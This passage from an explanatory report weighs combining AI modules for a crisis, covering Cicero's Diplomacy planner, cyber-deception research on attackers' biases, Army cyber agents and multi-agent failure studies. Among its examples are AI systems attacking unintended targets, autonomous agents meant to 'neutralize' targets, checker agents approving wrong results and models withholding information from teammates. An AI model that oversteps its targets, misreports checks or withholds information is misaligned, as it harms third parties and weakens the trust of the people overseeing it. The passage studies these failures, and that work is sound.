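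Cicero has a planner, a dialogue model that writes the messages, and a set of filters that reject bad messages. The dialogue model is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The researchers trained it further on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games between people.

The planner controls the dialogue model through an "intent", a list of the moves that Cicero and the recipient of the message are supposed to make. If the intent has Cicero taking Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the dialogue model might write a request for that support. The planner has already worked out which moves are legal and wise, so the dialogue model doesn't have to.

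To learn this, the dialogue model needed messages labelled with the moves they were about. The moves players actually made were poor labels, because players lie and change their minds. The researchers therefore trained another model to predict moves from conversations in which the players seemed honest, and used its predictions as labels. On a small test, these labels matched the messages 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler method.

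During a game, the intent contained the move that Cicero planned to make that turn. To choose the recipient's move, the planner considered only moves that the recipient was fairly likely to make, then picked the one that helped Cicero most. It repeated this whenever Cicero sent or received a message. As a result, Cicero was largely honest and mostly asked for moves that the other player had some reason to make.

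Diplomacy experts rated the messages that different versions of the dialogue model wrote in 126 situations. The figures are percentages of messages, before any filtering.

| Information the dialogue model received | Fitted the state of the game | Fitted Cicero's plan | Particularly good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62 | 76 | 21 |
| Conversation and game state | 84 | 83 | 29 |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87 | 93 | 37 |

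The intent clearly helped, though 7 per cent of messages still didn't fit the plan they were supposed to express. The filters caught some of these. A group of 16 classifiers detected 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a test. Another filter caught 65 per cent of messages that contradicted the intent, and rejected 24 per cent of all messages. A third used the planner to estimate how the other players would react to each message and rejected messages that would leave Cicero worse off, for example by revealing an attack. This third filter was a fairly weak safeguard, since experts preferred the messages it accepted to the ones it rejected in only 62 per cent of cases.

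Cicero's hand-offs could be this precise because Diplomacy has a standard notation for moves, in which an intent such as "fleet in the North Sea supports the army in Belgium to Holland" has one meaning. The ministry's modules have no such notation for "the convoys stop for nine hours", and no archive of 40,000 earlier crises to learn one from.

### How Cicero predicted other players

The planner had to forecast what each player would do. A model that only imitates people is unreliable here, because it can learn accidental links between what players write and what they do. A model that assumes everybody plays perfectly is also unreliable, because people don't. Cicero's planner assumed that each player chooses move probabilities π to maximise

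expected value − λ × D(π, τ)

Here τ is the set of probabilities that a model trained on human games gives to that player's moves. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from τ. The number λ sets the penalty for departing. The planner repeatedly updated its forecasts for all the players, and in each update the probability of a move *a* was proportional to

τ(*a*) × e^(Q(*a*)/λ)

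where Q(*a*) is the move's expected value, given the current forecast of what the others will do.

Suppose the human-trained model gives an ally an 80 per cent chance of helping Cicero and a 20 per cent chance of attacking it, and that attacking would be worth 1 point more to the ally than helping. The forecast chance of an attack is then 22 per cent with λ = 10, 40 per cent with λ = 1 and 93 per cent with λ = 0.25. Lowering λ therefore shifts the forecast from how people usually play towards the action worth more to the ally.

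Conversation affects the forecast through τ, since people who have just agreed to a truce attack less often. Bakhtin and colleagues show this with three different English replies to a truce offered by Cicero, which was playing France. When England accepted, Cicero put the chance of an English retreat at 85 per cent and moved its own fleet away. When England replied angrily, Cicero put the chance of an attack at about 90 per cent and attacked first. When England agreed only if Cicero abandoned two territories, Cicero moved its fleet away but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable.

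Cicero, which had no lie detector, judged a promise partly by what people usually do after making one and partly by whether breaking it would benefit the player. The ministry's psychology module could forecast the neighbour's cabinet the same way, but somebody would have to choose λ, and in the example above changing λ alone moved the risk from 22 to 93 per cent. Meta's researchers had 125,261 games for developing and checking their methods, whereas an official who sets λ for a foreign cabinet has almost nothing to check it against.

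### The 40-game result

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 opponents who did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, while its opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. In a seven-player game, equally good players would average about 14 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game, and it won a tournament with 21 participants.

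The league allowed only five minutes of negotiation per turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, because people in a hurry make similar ones, and that longer negotiations would be harder for it. They also point out that Cicero evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn and did not plan how to build trust over a whole game.

The result shows that the combined system worked, but not how much the conversation contributed. Cicero might have won by persuading other players to help it or by moving its armies better than they did.

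### Did Cicero win by planning or by persuasion?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They first ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three copies in each game able to send messages and the other four unable to. The messages were either Cicero's normal ones, only those about moves in the game, or random messages from old games.

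The kind of message made almost no difference. Messages about moves did best, but they added only 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France rather than Russia added 2.8, so the luck of the starting position mattered 14 times as much.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. The supply centres are better evidence of its skill. Cicero averaged more of them than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was smallest for Italy (4.1 to 3.9) and largest for Austria (7.9 to 1.0).

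To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves before negotiating. Cicero's planner already recorded its own plans. They counted persuasion as successful when one player suggested a move that another had not planned, and the other then made it. People and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8 per cent of their messages. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of attempts on other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent. When the software used to find these cases reported one, it was right 81 per cent of the time.

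Some of this gap may come from distrust of machines. The players knew a program was taking part, and by the end of a game they could usually identify it. They suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from people. Yet according to the researchers' software, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. This comparison is rough because the software was right only about half the time. The opponents in the 2022 league didn't know they were facing a program, so Cicero may have persuaded them more easily.

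Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero relies on strategy. That seems right if the alternative is persuasion, which apparently mattered little. But even without its messages, Cicero has a kind of psychology module, because its planner forecasts moves with a model trained on human games. Meta's earlier program had no such model and failed, which suggests that predicting people mattered a lot.

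General-purpose language models can now play a full game of Diplomacy without the separate planner that Meta needed for Cicero. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets any language model negotiate and move without special training. The larger models played best and the smaller ones still played adequately, though this doesn't show that any of them would beat Cicero.

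*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models negotiate. A language model labels the tactics in each message, such as justifying a past move, and the researchers examine which tactics go with success. This is more detailed than asking whether messages help at all. But winning probably changes how players write, so a link between a tactic and success doesn't show that the tactic works.

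### ReSCIND: psychology and cyber defence

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the ReSCIND programme in 2023 to apply psychology to cyber defence, which mostly looks for flaws in machines. According to IARPA's *ReSCIND* page, the programme aims to make attackers waste time and effort by exploiting their cognitive biases, which are predictable errors of judgement. IARPA planned it to last 45 months.

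IARPA asks the programme's contractors for two components. A sensor uses ordinary network data to estimate which biases an attacker has. A trigger is something in the network, such as a decoy file, that brings out a bias. IARPA wants the contractors to combine the two into defences that adapt automatically to each attacker.

That plan depends on hackers having the same biases as other people. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists more than a dozen studies, including one that tested over 17 biases on 420 people with some knowledge of computer security. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports that another, with 111 cyber experts, found 81 per cent of the biases it tested for. The assumption therefore seems sound, but detecting a bias during an attack and using it is much harder than showing that hackers have biases.

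### GAMBiT's sensor

GAMBiT, one of the ReSCIND projects, comes closest to a full composite. Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, describe how its parts pass information along a chain:

1. An intrusion-detection program raises alerts about suspicious network traffic.
2. A language model translates the alerts into a list of attack techniques with the time of each.
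3. Rules written by security experts add context, such as whether an attempt succeeded.
4. A psychological model uses this list to estimate which of five biases the attacker has.
5. A defender agent uses the estimates to choose the next deception.

The researchers have built the first four steps. The fifth is still a plan.

The second step turns technical data into something a psychological model can use, similar to the ministry's problem of turning "scheduler offline" into "convoys stop". The language model sometimes invented techniques that weren't in the data. The researchers checked its output for ten participants, corrected the instructions, then rechecked about three of the ten and found no more inventions. This was a sensible precaution, but the rechecked sample was small.

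The fourth step has a more basic problem. The table gives the main behaviour that raises the score for each bias.

| Bias | Usual meaning | What raises its score |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | Giving too much weight to the latest evidence | Repeating an action that just worked, or dropping one that just failed |
| Confirmation bias | Ignoring evidence against a belief | Continuing with an action that works less often than expected |
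| Sunk-cost fallacy | Continuing because of effort already spent | Continuing to attack a machine that is no longer worth it |
| Loss aversion | Fearing losses more than valuing equal gains | Preferring actions with a low risk of discovery |
| Availability bias | Favouring what comes easily to mind | Choosing accounts with names like "admin" |

The sensor would count a sensible attacker's behaviour as evidence of bias, including repeating what works, dropping what fails, avoiding discovery and looking for administrators' accounts. Persisting with a failing action would count too, as confirmation bias. Software would scale the five scores to add up to 1 before the defender agent received them, so even an attacker with no biases would appear biased.

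Beltz and colleagues admit part of this. They note that administrators' accounts often do have "admin" in their names, so attacking those accounts is rational, but they reply that a defender can exploit the habit whether or not it is rational. This is a good reply, but it also suggests that the defender may not need the psychology, because placing a decoy account only requires knowing that attackers go for accounts named "admin".

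### What happened to the attackers

The GAMBiT researchers tested the triggers by having 61 skilled participants attack a simulated company network for two days. Forty-one faced a network with triggers, and 20 faced the same network without them. One trigger was a group of accounts that seemed to have administrator privileges but didn't. Another was a note offering credentials that looked like a shortcut.

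The participants who faced triggers made less progress into the network (p = 0.0495) and aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the real route to the data (p = 0.003). They also set off more alerts. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the triggers had no effect. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, and the result for progress only just meets that threshold. The groups also took part months apart, so other differences between them may have contributed.

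More importantly, the experiment tested the triggers without the rest of the composite. People had placed them in the network in advance, so the sensor chose none of them, and they stayed the same whatever the attacker did. The experiment is evidence that well-designed decoys slow attackers down, but not that modelling each attacker's mind makes decoys work better.

*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 of the same participants and found no significant effect of the triggers (p = 0.19). This contradicts the earlier result less than it seems to, because the test compared how many attack techniques the two groups used overall rather than how far they got.

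Kim and colleagues focused more on the questionnaires that participants had completed beforehand. They found 12 significant links between psychological traits and attack techniques. For example, people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines more often, relative to how much they scanned the network. Links like these could help a defender predict an intruder's next step.

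The statistics are weaker than they look, however. The counts varied about 3.6 times as much as the statistical model assumed. This usually makes tests less conservative, because the calculated margins of error are too small, although Kim and colleagues write that it makes theirs more conservative. A common rough correction multiplies each margin of error by the square root of 3.64, or about 1.9. With this correction, none of the 12 links is significant at the usual level, although two of the four questionnaires still predict the choice of techniques overall.

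Defenders also can't use questionnaires to assess an intruder's psychology. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans and Gurney, 2025) uses language models to find signs of loss aversion in notes that participants wrote during their attacks. This may help researchers understand attackers, but real intruders don't share their notes. In the ministry's logistics network, defenders would have only logs and alerts as evidence.

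### Other ReSCIND experiments

SRI International, a US research institute, ran its experiments at two hacker conferences. In *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense*, Hitaj, Denker and colleagues (2025) asked participants to break into a practice website with two pages, only one of which had a flaw. In the version meant to trigger the bias, the site's logs mentioned the safe page far more often. The researchers expected participants to try that page first.

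They didn't, at either conference or in either challenge. The researchers then compared how long people spent on each page. In one challenge, participants at the Bangkok conference who saw the misleading logs averaged 31 seconds per visit on the safe page, compared with 10 seconds for the others. At the Turin conference, those who saw the misleading logs spent less time on the flawed page, 6 seconds compared with 17. The other challenge showed no clear differences in time spent.

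This result is hard to interpret. The Bangkok comparison involved 16 people, and the times varied enormously. Repeat visits counted as separate data points, so one person who kept returning could have had a large influence. Hitaj and colleagues present the extra time on the safe page as a success in their summary. They later call it the opposite of what they expected, even though it fits their stated hypothesis. They reasonably conclude that the triggers need more study.

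Charles River Analytics, another contractor, is much more confident. Its article *How cyberpsychology is shaping the future of cyber defense* reports that all five of the company's studies showed some ability to manipulate attackers or reduce their success. The two most effective techniques were threatening something the attackers had already gained and making unimportant machines look out of date. But the article gives no effect sizes, and the company is seeking a larger follow-on contract. IARPA lists 34 participants for each of those two experiments, so even a real effect would be difficult to measure precisely.

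*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) examines the defender's side using a simple game on a six-machine network. It uses cognitive hierarchy theory, in which people think only a limited number of steps ahead about one another, to produce a forecast for the game's display. The two versions of the game for human defenders did not differ reliably in how well people protected the network, though the study could have detected only large differences. Human defenders tended to repeat choices that had worked and avoid those that had failed, while the automated defenders did not. GAMBiT's sensor would have classified those people as showing base-rate neglect.

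All these experiments used human attackers, but an intruder may now be an AI agent. Sean Guarino, who leads Charles River's project, suggests that defenders could exploit the biases of AI systems in the same way. That may be possible, but it would take new experiments, since a decoy designed for a tired human may not work on software.

The ministry could still use a simple version of this research. A few decoys that delayed the intruder by several hours could make the ministry's slow plan safe, and the ministry would not need to know why they worked.

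Joining tools within cyber defence is easier in one respect, because one tool can often test another's output. DARPA, the US military research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, and the systems in it combined language models with conventional program analysis. When a language model flags a possible flaw, an ordinary program can often run the code and check whether it fails. GAMBiT has no comparable test for whether an intruder is averse to losses.

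### Military planning and cyber agents

The US military's Thunderforge project applies AI agents to planning, and the US Army is training agents for cyber work. Public information about the Army's agents is limited to official statements and planning documents, which are poor evidence of how well the agents perform.

In August 2026, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, described agents that fill specific jobs in the cyber force. According to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions as humans keep control*, the jobs include developer, data engineer and host analyst (a specialist who examines individual computers). Each agent has to qualify under standards similar to those for people. If it makes a mistake, staff correct it and give it more training. A team of about ten people, Task Force Lexington, looks after the agents.

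The Army already uses agents to search its networks for intruders and help manage security risks. Staff review the agents' work, and commanders decide which tasks to delegate. Eubank said that the Army had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". The article gives no error rates, detection rates or comparison with human analysts, so it shows that the agents are in use but not how well they perform.

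Two months later, Sam Biddle of The Intercept reported on a more ambitious project in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (2026). Army Cyber Command had sent potential contractors documents about a platform called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose agents would move through computer networks by themselves. Their tasks would include "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Biddle calls the programme nascent, and nobody has yet published a test of whether ECHOTRIBBLE can do what the Army wants.

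David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous agents such a task is incredibly dangerous, because AI systems have already knowingly attacked systems that were not their intended targets. His objection also applies to defence. If the ministry's cyber-defence module could act alone and mistook a civilian server for the intruder's base, it could attack another country's network while carrying out a repair.

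ECHOTRIBBLE does not necessarily contradict Eubank's assurance, since Eubank was describing the agents the Army had in August and the documents describe a system the Army would like to have. Neither account describes software that weighs a cyber operation against diplomatic or military alternatives. According to Eubank, commanders set missions and decide how much risk to accept, so people still connect the cyber agents to the wider strategy.

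### How close anyone has come to joining all three

None of these systems combines all three of the ministry's fields. Cicero does not cover cyber defence, ReSCIND does not cover military strategy, and the Army's published descriptions of its agents do not mention a model of how an opponent thinks.

GAMBiT's planned defender agent would come closest. It would observe an attacker through network data, estimate the attacker's biases, and simulate how the attacker would respond to each possible deception before choosing one. This is the ministry's calculation on a very small scale, since the agent would plan only within the network and forecast only one hacker's behaviour.

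The ministry would need a second psychological model for the neighbour's cabinet, and the two models could lead to different recommendations. A decoy that keeps the intruder busy until morning gives technicians time to isolate the depots. But if the intruder recognises the decoy, the neighbour's general staff may learn that the ministry has found the break-in hours before the private message arrives.

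## How errors and coordination costs limit a composite

If the ministry needs all three modules to be right, the composite is less reliable than any one of them. Suppose each module is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. All three are then right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9 per cent of cases. A check that corrects half of each module's errors raises each module to 95 per cent and the composite to 85.7 per cent.

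Longer sequences fail more often. The ministry's exchange between officials, orchestrator and modules had ten steps. If each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time, all ten succeed only about 60 per cent of the time. For the whole sequence to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Checks also introduce errors. If the check in the first example made 2 per cent of the correct answers wrong, the composite's accuracy would fall from 85.7 to 81 per cent.

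These figures make the ministry's system look slightly worse than it is, because a small error does not always change the recommendation. The slow plan ranks first whenever the fast plan's risk of escalation is above 5 per cent, so it still ranks first if the psychology module reports a risk of 8 per cent when the true risk is 10 per cent.

Real modules also don't fail independently. If all three always failed on the same cases, they would all be right 90 per cent of the time, but if no two ever failed on the same case, that would fall to 70 per cent. Shared weaknesses therefore help a composite that needs every module to be right, but they hurt checking and voting, which work only if one module is right when another is wrong.

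### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

The usual argument for asking several models comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about voting. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and voters err independently, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a paper on AI trading signals, points out that models with the same training data, design or prompts tend to fail on the same questions, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

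Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An integrator who buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less variety than expected.

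The same study found that a model marking another's work approves a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. The arithmetic above assumed that the check corrected half of each module's errors. If the checker shared most of the modules' blind spots and corrected only a tenth of their errors, the composite would be right 75 per cent of the time.

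*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken voting. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Part of this gap comes from giving weaker models a vote. But for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, so the vote often failed to select a correct answer that was available.

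Forecasting is closer to the ministry's problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors always rose and fell together. These figures exaggerate how far the models share misconceptions, because events that nobody could have predicted also produce correlated errors. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, although neither had made a mistake.

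Agreement between modules is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose two psychology modules each judge correctly, 80 per cent of the time, whether a foreign government will escalate. If their errors are independent, they are right 94 per cent of the time when they agree. Now suppose that something in their common training data misleads them both in one case in ten, and they err independently in the rest. Each is still right 80 per cent of the time, but when they agree, they are right only 86 per cent of the time. Adding more modules of this kind could never raise the majority's accuracy above 90 per cent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves more generally that, with equally correlated models, the error rate can settle at a fixed limit however many models vote.

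### An experiment with 260 configurations

Coordination also has a cost even when every module is good. The largest controlled study of this cost is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a team from Google and MIT. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks in five arrangements:

- a single agent
- an unchecked team, in which three agents worked separately and software joined their answers without comparing them
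- an orchestrated team, with an orchestrator and three agents
- a debating team, in which three agents discussed the task for three rounds
- a hybrid, which was an orchestrated team whose members could also message each other

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Each arrangement had the same prompts, tools and average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) per task. A team therefore had to use some of its tokens on internal messages, while a single agent could use all of them on the problem.

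The table shows the single agent's score (the single-agent baseline) and the relative change for two kinds of team, averaged over the models.

| Task | Single agent (per cent) | Orchestrated team | Unchecked team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8 | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | −1% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | −19% | +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2 | −3% | −15% |
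| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | −50% | −70% |

Orchestrated teams had the largest gain, 80.8 per cent on financial analysis (from 34.9 to 63.1), and unchecked teams had the largest loss, 70.0 per cent on planning (from 56.8 to 17.0). The average change across all the teams was −0.3 per cent.

The records of individual runs help explain the difference. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, without waiting for each other. The Minecraft tasks required a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work.

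Across all tasks, an orchestrated team averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent averaged 7.2. With the same budget, that leaves roughly 170 tokens of reasoning per turn for the team and 670 for the single agent.

### What the error figures and the 45 per cent rule mean

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that unchecked teams amplified errors 17.2 times and orchestrated teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the text that agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Overall, unchecked teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the 53 per cent rate for single agents. Orchestrated teams failed on 54 per cent.

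Central checking reduced some kinds of error. Agents in orchestrated teams left out a needed earlier fact in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. This is encouraging for the ministry, whose composite must carry details such as the nine-hour halt through each hand-off. But misunderstandings between agents and similar coordination failures were more common in hybrid teams, where agents could also message each other directly. They affected 12.4 per cent of cases in hybrids, compared with 1.8 per cent in orchestrated teams.

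The study's best-known rule is that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once the single-agent baseline exceeds about 45 per cent. The idea is sensible, since a single agent that already does well leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. But the threshold is much less certain than it looks. The researchers calculated it by dividing one estimated effect by another. The first was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the second was no longer significant once they allowed for results from the same benchmark being related (p = 0.105).

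One finding that did survive that correction is that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher (p = 0.004), but this mostly shows that easy tasks are easy for teams too. Another surviving result suggests that errors do more harm on tasks a single agent already does well (p = 0.030), which gives the rule some support.

The rule correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, but each combination had only 20 tasks. The averages also include clear exceptions. Debating teams gained 5.6 per cent on office tasks, where the baseline was 62.9, and orchestrated teams lost 19 per cent on command-line tasks, where the baseline was 34.4. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule and not a universal principle, which seems right.

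Their full statistical model explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores among configurations held back from the fitting (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A simpler version, which used only the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the measurements of coordination added very little. The full version was better at ranking the arrangements and identified the best one for 87 per cent of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tried three newer AI models on web research, the full version wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid would be best.

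For the ministry, the biggest limitation is that nearly all the teams consisted of copies of one model with different instructions, so they couldn't combine different strengths. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. The orchestrated ones scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams made only of the stronger model, while the debating ones gained 2 points. But these teams mixed general-purpose models, mostly a strong one with a weak one, rather than specialists in psychology and network defence. The study is good evidence of how much coordination can reduce performance, but little evidence of how much specialist training could add.

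### Where teams go wrong

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for the causes of failure in 1,642 records of runs by seven multi-agent frameworks, which are software kits for building teams of agents. They identified 14 types of failure in three categories:

- **System design** accounted for 44.2 per cent of the failures. For example, an agent might disregard its instructions.
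- **Misalignment between agents** accounted for 32.3 per cent. For example, an agent might proceed with an ambiguous request instead of asking what it meant.
- **Checking** accounted for the remaining 23.5 per cent. For example, an agent might stop too early or approve a wrong result.

If an orchestrator described the halt in fuel convoys as "nine hours of maintenance", the failure would belong in the second category, especially if the psychology module didn't check what the maintenance would interrupt. Software can easily miss such a failure. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that runs with wrong results often finish without an error signal.

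The frameworks failed on between 41 and 86.7 per cent of tasks. Those rates come from older models and are probably too high for today's, but bad checking is still common. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Flash approved something incorrect in 66 per cent of failed runs and 14 per cent of successful ones. Some of this link is automatic, since a run usually has to let an error through to fail. One fix is to compare the result with the original goal as well as checking each step. Meiklejohn (2026) reports in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that this improved results by 15.6 per cent in Cemri and colleagues' tests. At the ministry, this would mean checking whether the chosen plan gets the intruder out without alarming the neighbour, as well as whether the ranking followed from the numbers.

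More capable models don't necessarily cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models instructed to maximise their group's revenue, in a setting where helping others brought no disadvantage to the helper. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, and explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the performance of models that had lacked the skill to cooperate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one did alone.

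### Teams that serve users

The benchmarks behind the 45 per cent rule involved no users, but the ministry's composite would have to deal with officials who supply information late and change their minds. Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* They used about 7,950 conversations in which a language model played the customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company.

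One experiment compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent looked up and changed records, and an adviser interpreted company policy. The team could write about four times as much text as a single agent needed for a fairly long conversation.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and business that passed the main technical checks, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average (95 per cent interval 12 to 44). The single agent scored clearly below 45 per cent, the range where the rule predicts that a team should help, in only two combinations, and the team lost those by 13 and 22 points. Without a spending limit, the team matched the single agent in one of these, at 5.5 times the single agent's usual cost, and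 still lost by 10 points in the other.

About a third of the team's conversations ended because the team had used up its budget. The team also more often failed to make a change the customer needed. The expected benefit was fewer wrongful changes to the database, but the difference (43 conversations compared with 55) was too small to distinguish from chance.

The design of the team explains some of this. Only the database agent could see the descriptions of the database tools, so the orchestrator had to guess what it could order. As a result, the database agent exactly followed only 25 per cent of the orchestrator's orders to change a record. Showing the orchestrator the descriptions raised this to 72 per cent in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the main experiment with the improved version.

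A single agent that planned and reviewed its own work, under the same spending limit as the team, beat the team by 24 and 8 points in the two combinations where the rule predicts a gain. The team's loss therefore came mainly from dividing the work or from hiding the tool descriptions from the planner, rather than from planning and reviewing.

This is strong evidence against one badly informed team of copies, but much weaker evidence against teams in general. The result also depended on the simulated customer. When a different model played the customer, the combination that had tied showed a 10-point gain for the team. Still, the ministry could easily make the same design mistake. It has a good reason to give only the cyber-defence module access to the firewall, but the orchestrator needs an accurate description of what that module can do. Otherwise it might order the isolation of a single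 depot on a network where two depots share a connection.

### What the ministry can do in parallel

Some of the ministry's work can be done in parallel, as in financial analysis, and some must be done in order, as in Minecraft. The psychology module can study the neighbour's leaders while the cyber-defence module traces the intruder and the strategy module lists diplomatic options. But the modules can't forecast how the neighbour would react to a containment plan until they have the plan, and they can't produce the final ranking until they have the forecasts. The duty officer then has to approve the chosen plan before anything is disconnected.

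Suppose listing the containment plans takes 30 minutes, forecasting the reaction to each of the two plans takes 20, ranking them takes 10 and checking the latest logs takes 15. Done one after another, these jobs take 95 minutes. If the ministry runs both forecasts and the log check at the same time, the total falls to 60 minutes. Extra modules can't shorten this further. The intruder may have moved since the log check, so it would be wise to repeat the check just before approval, which brings the total to 75 minutes.

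### How a misreading becomes an action

Suppose the psychology module is wrong about the neighbour's intentions. The neighbour's leaders have stayed calm through years of border incidents, and the module infers that they would do almost anything to avoid a clash. It assigns each plan a 1 per cent chance of causing escalation, with high confidence. The true figures are still 10 per cent for the fast plan and 2 per cent for the slow one.

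The strategy module then calculates 1 + 1 = 2 points of harm for the fast plan and 4 + 1 = 5 for the slow one, and correctly ranks the fast plan first. The orchestrator finds nothing missing. The duty officer sees that the fast plan's risk would have to reach 4 per cent to reverse the ranking, judges that margin wide enough, and approves the plan. The cyber-defence module takes the scheduler offline without a technical fault, and the convoys stop. The ministry has chosen a plan with 11 points of expected harm over one with 6, although only one module made a mistake.

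The module's confidence makes the mistake harder to catch. A range of 1 to 15 per cent would have given the officer a reason to ask questions. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a prediction-market test, where a chain of agents produced a confident probability because later agents hadn't checked whether earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Letting the modules debate isn't a reliable remedy, because in another of the paper's cases, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

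A second psychology module built on the same language model might well give the same 1 per cent forecast. The officer would learn more by asking what the forecast is based on, and whether the neighbour has ever seen the convoys stop without warning. An analyst with separate sources might know that the neighbour's general staff treats such a halt as a sign of attack.

Officials can also work out how much doubt should change their decision. The fast plan is better by 3 points if the module's assessment of the neighbour is correct, but the slow plan is better by 5 if the assessment is wrong in the way described. The slow plan is therefore better if the chance of that error is above 37.5 per cent. Officials would have to estimate that chance themselves, because the module has no record of forecasts in similar crises.

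## Specialised modules compared with one general model

The ministry might not need three specialist modules. One leading general model can forecast the neighbour's reaction, rank the responses and plan the network repair if it has the right information and tools. Before ChatGPT, researchers were already debating whether broad ability in AI would come from many specialist systems or from one general system. If it comes from one general system, some of the reasons for combining specialist modules no longer apply.

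### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single mind pursuing its own goals. He proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI systems do tasks for people and one of the services is developing new ones. A ministry without a module for predicting the actions of foreign general staffs could order one. With enough services, people could get almost any job done, even though no single system had every skill.

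AI research also consists of tasks. As services take over more of these tasks, new services are developed faster, so AI could improve at an accelerating rate without any system rewriting itself. Drexler expected self-modifying agents to become easier to build but less useful, because services would already provide most of what people wanted from them.

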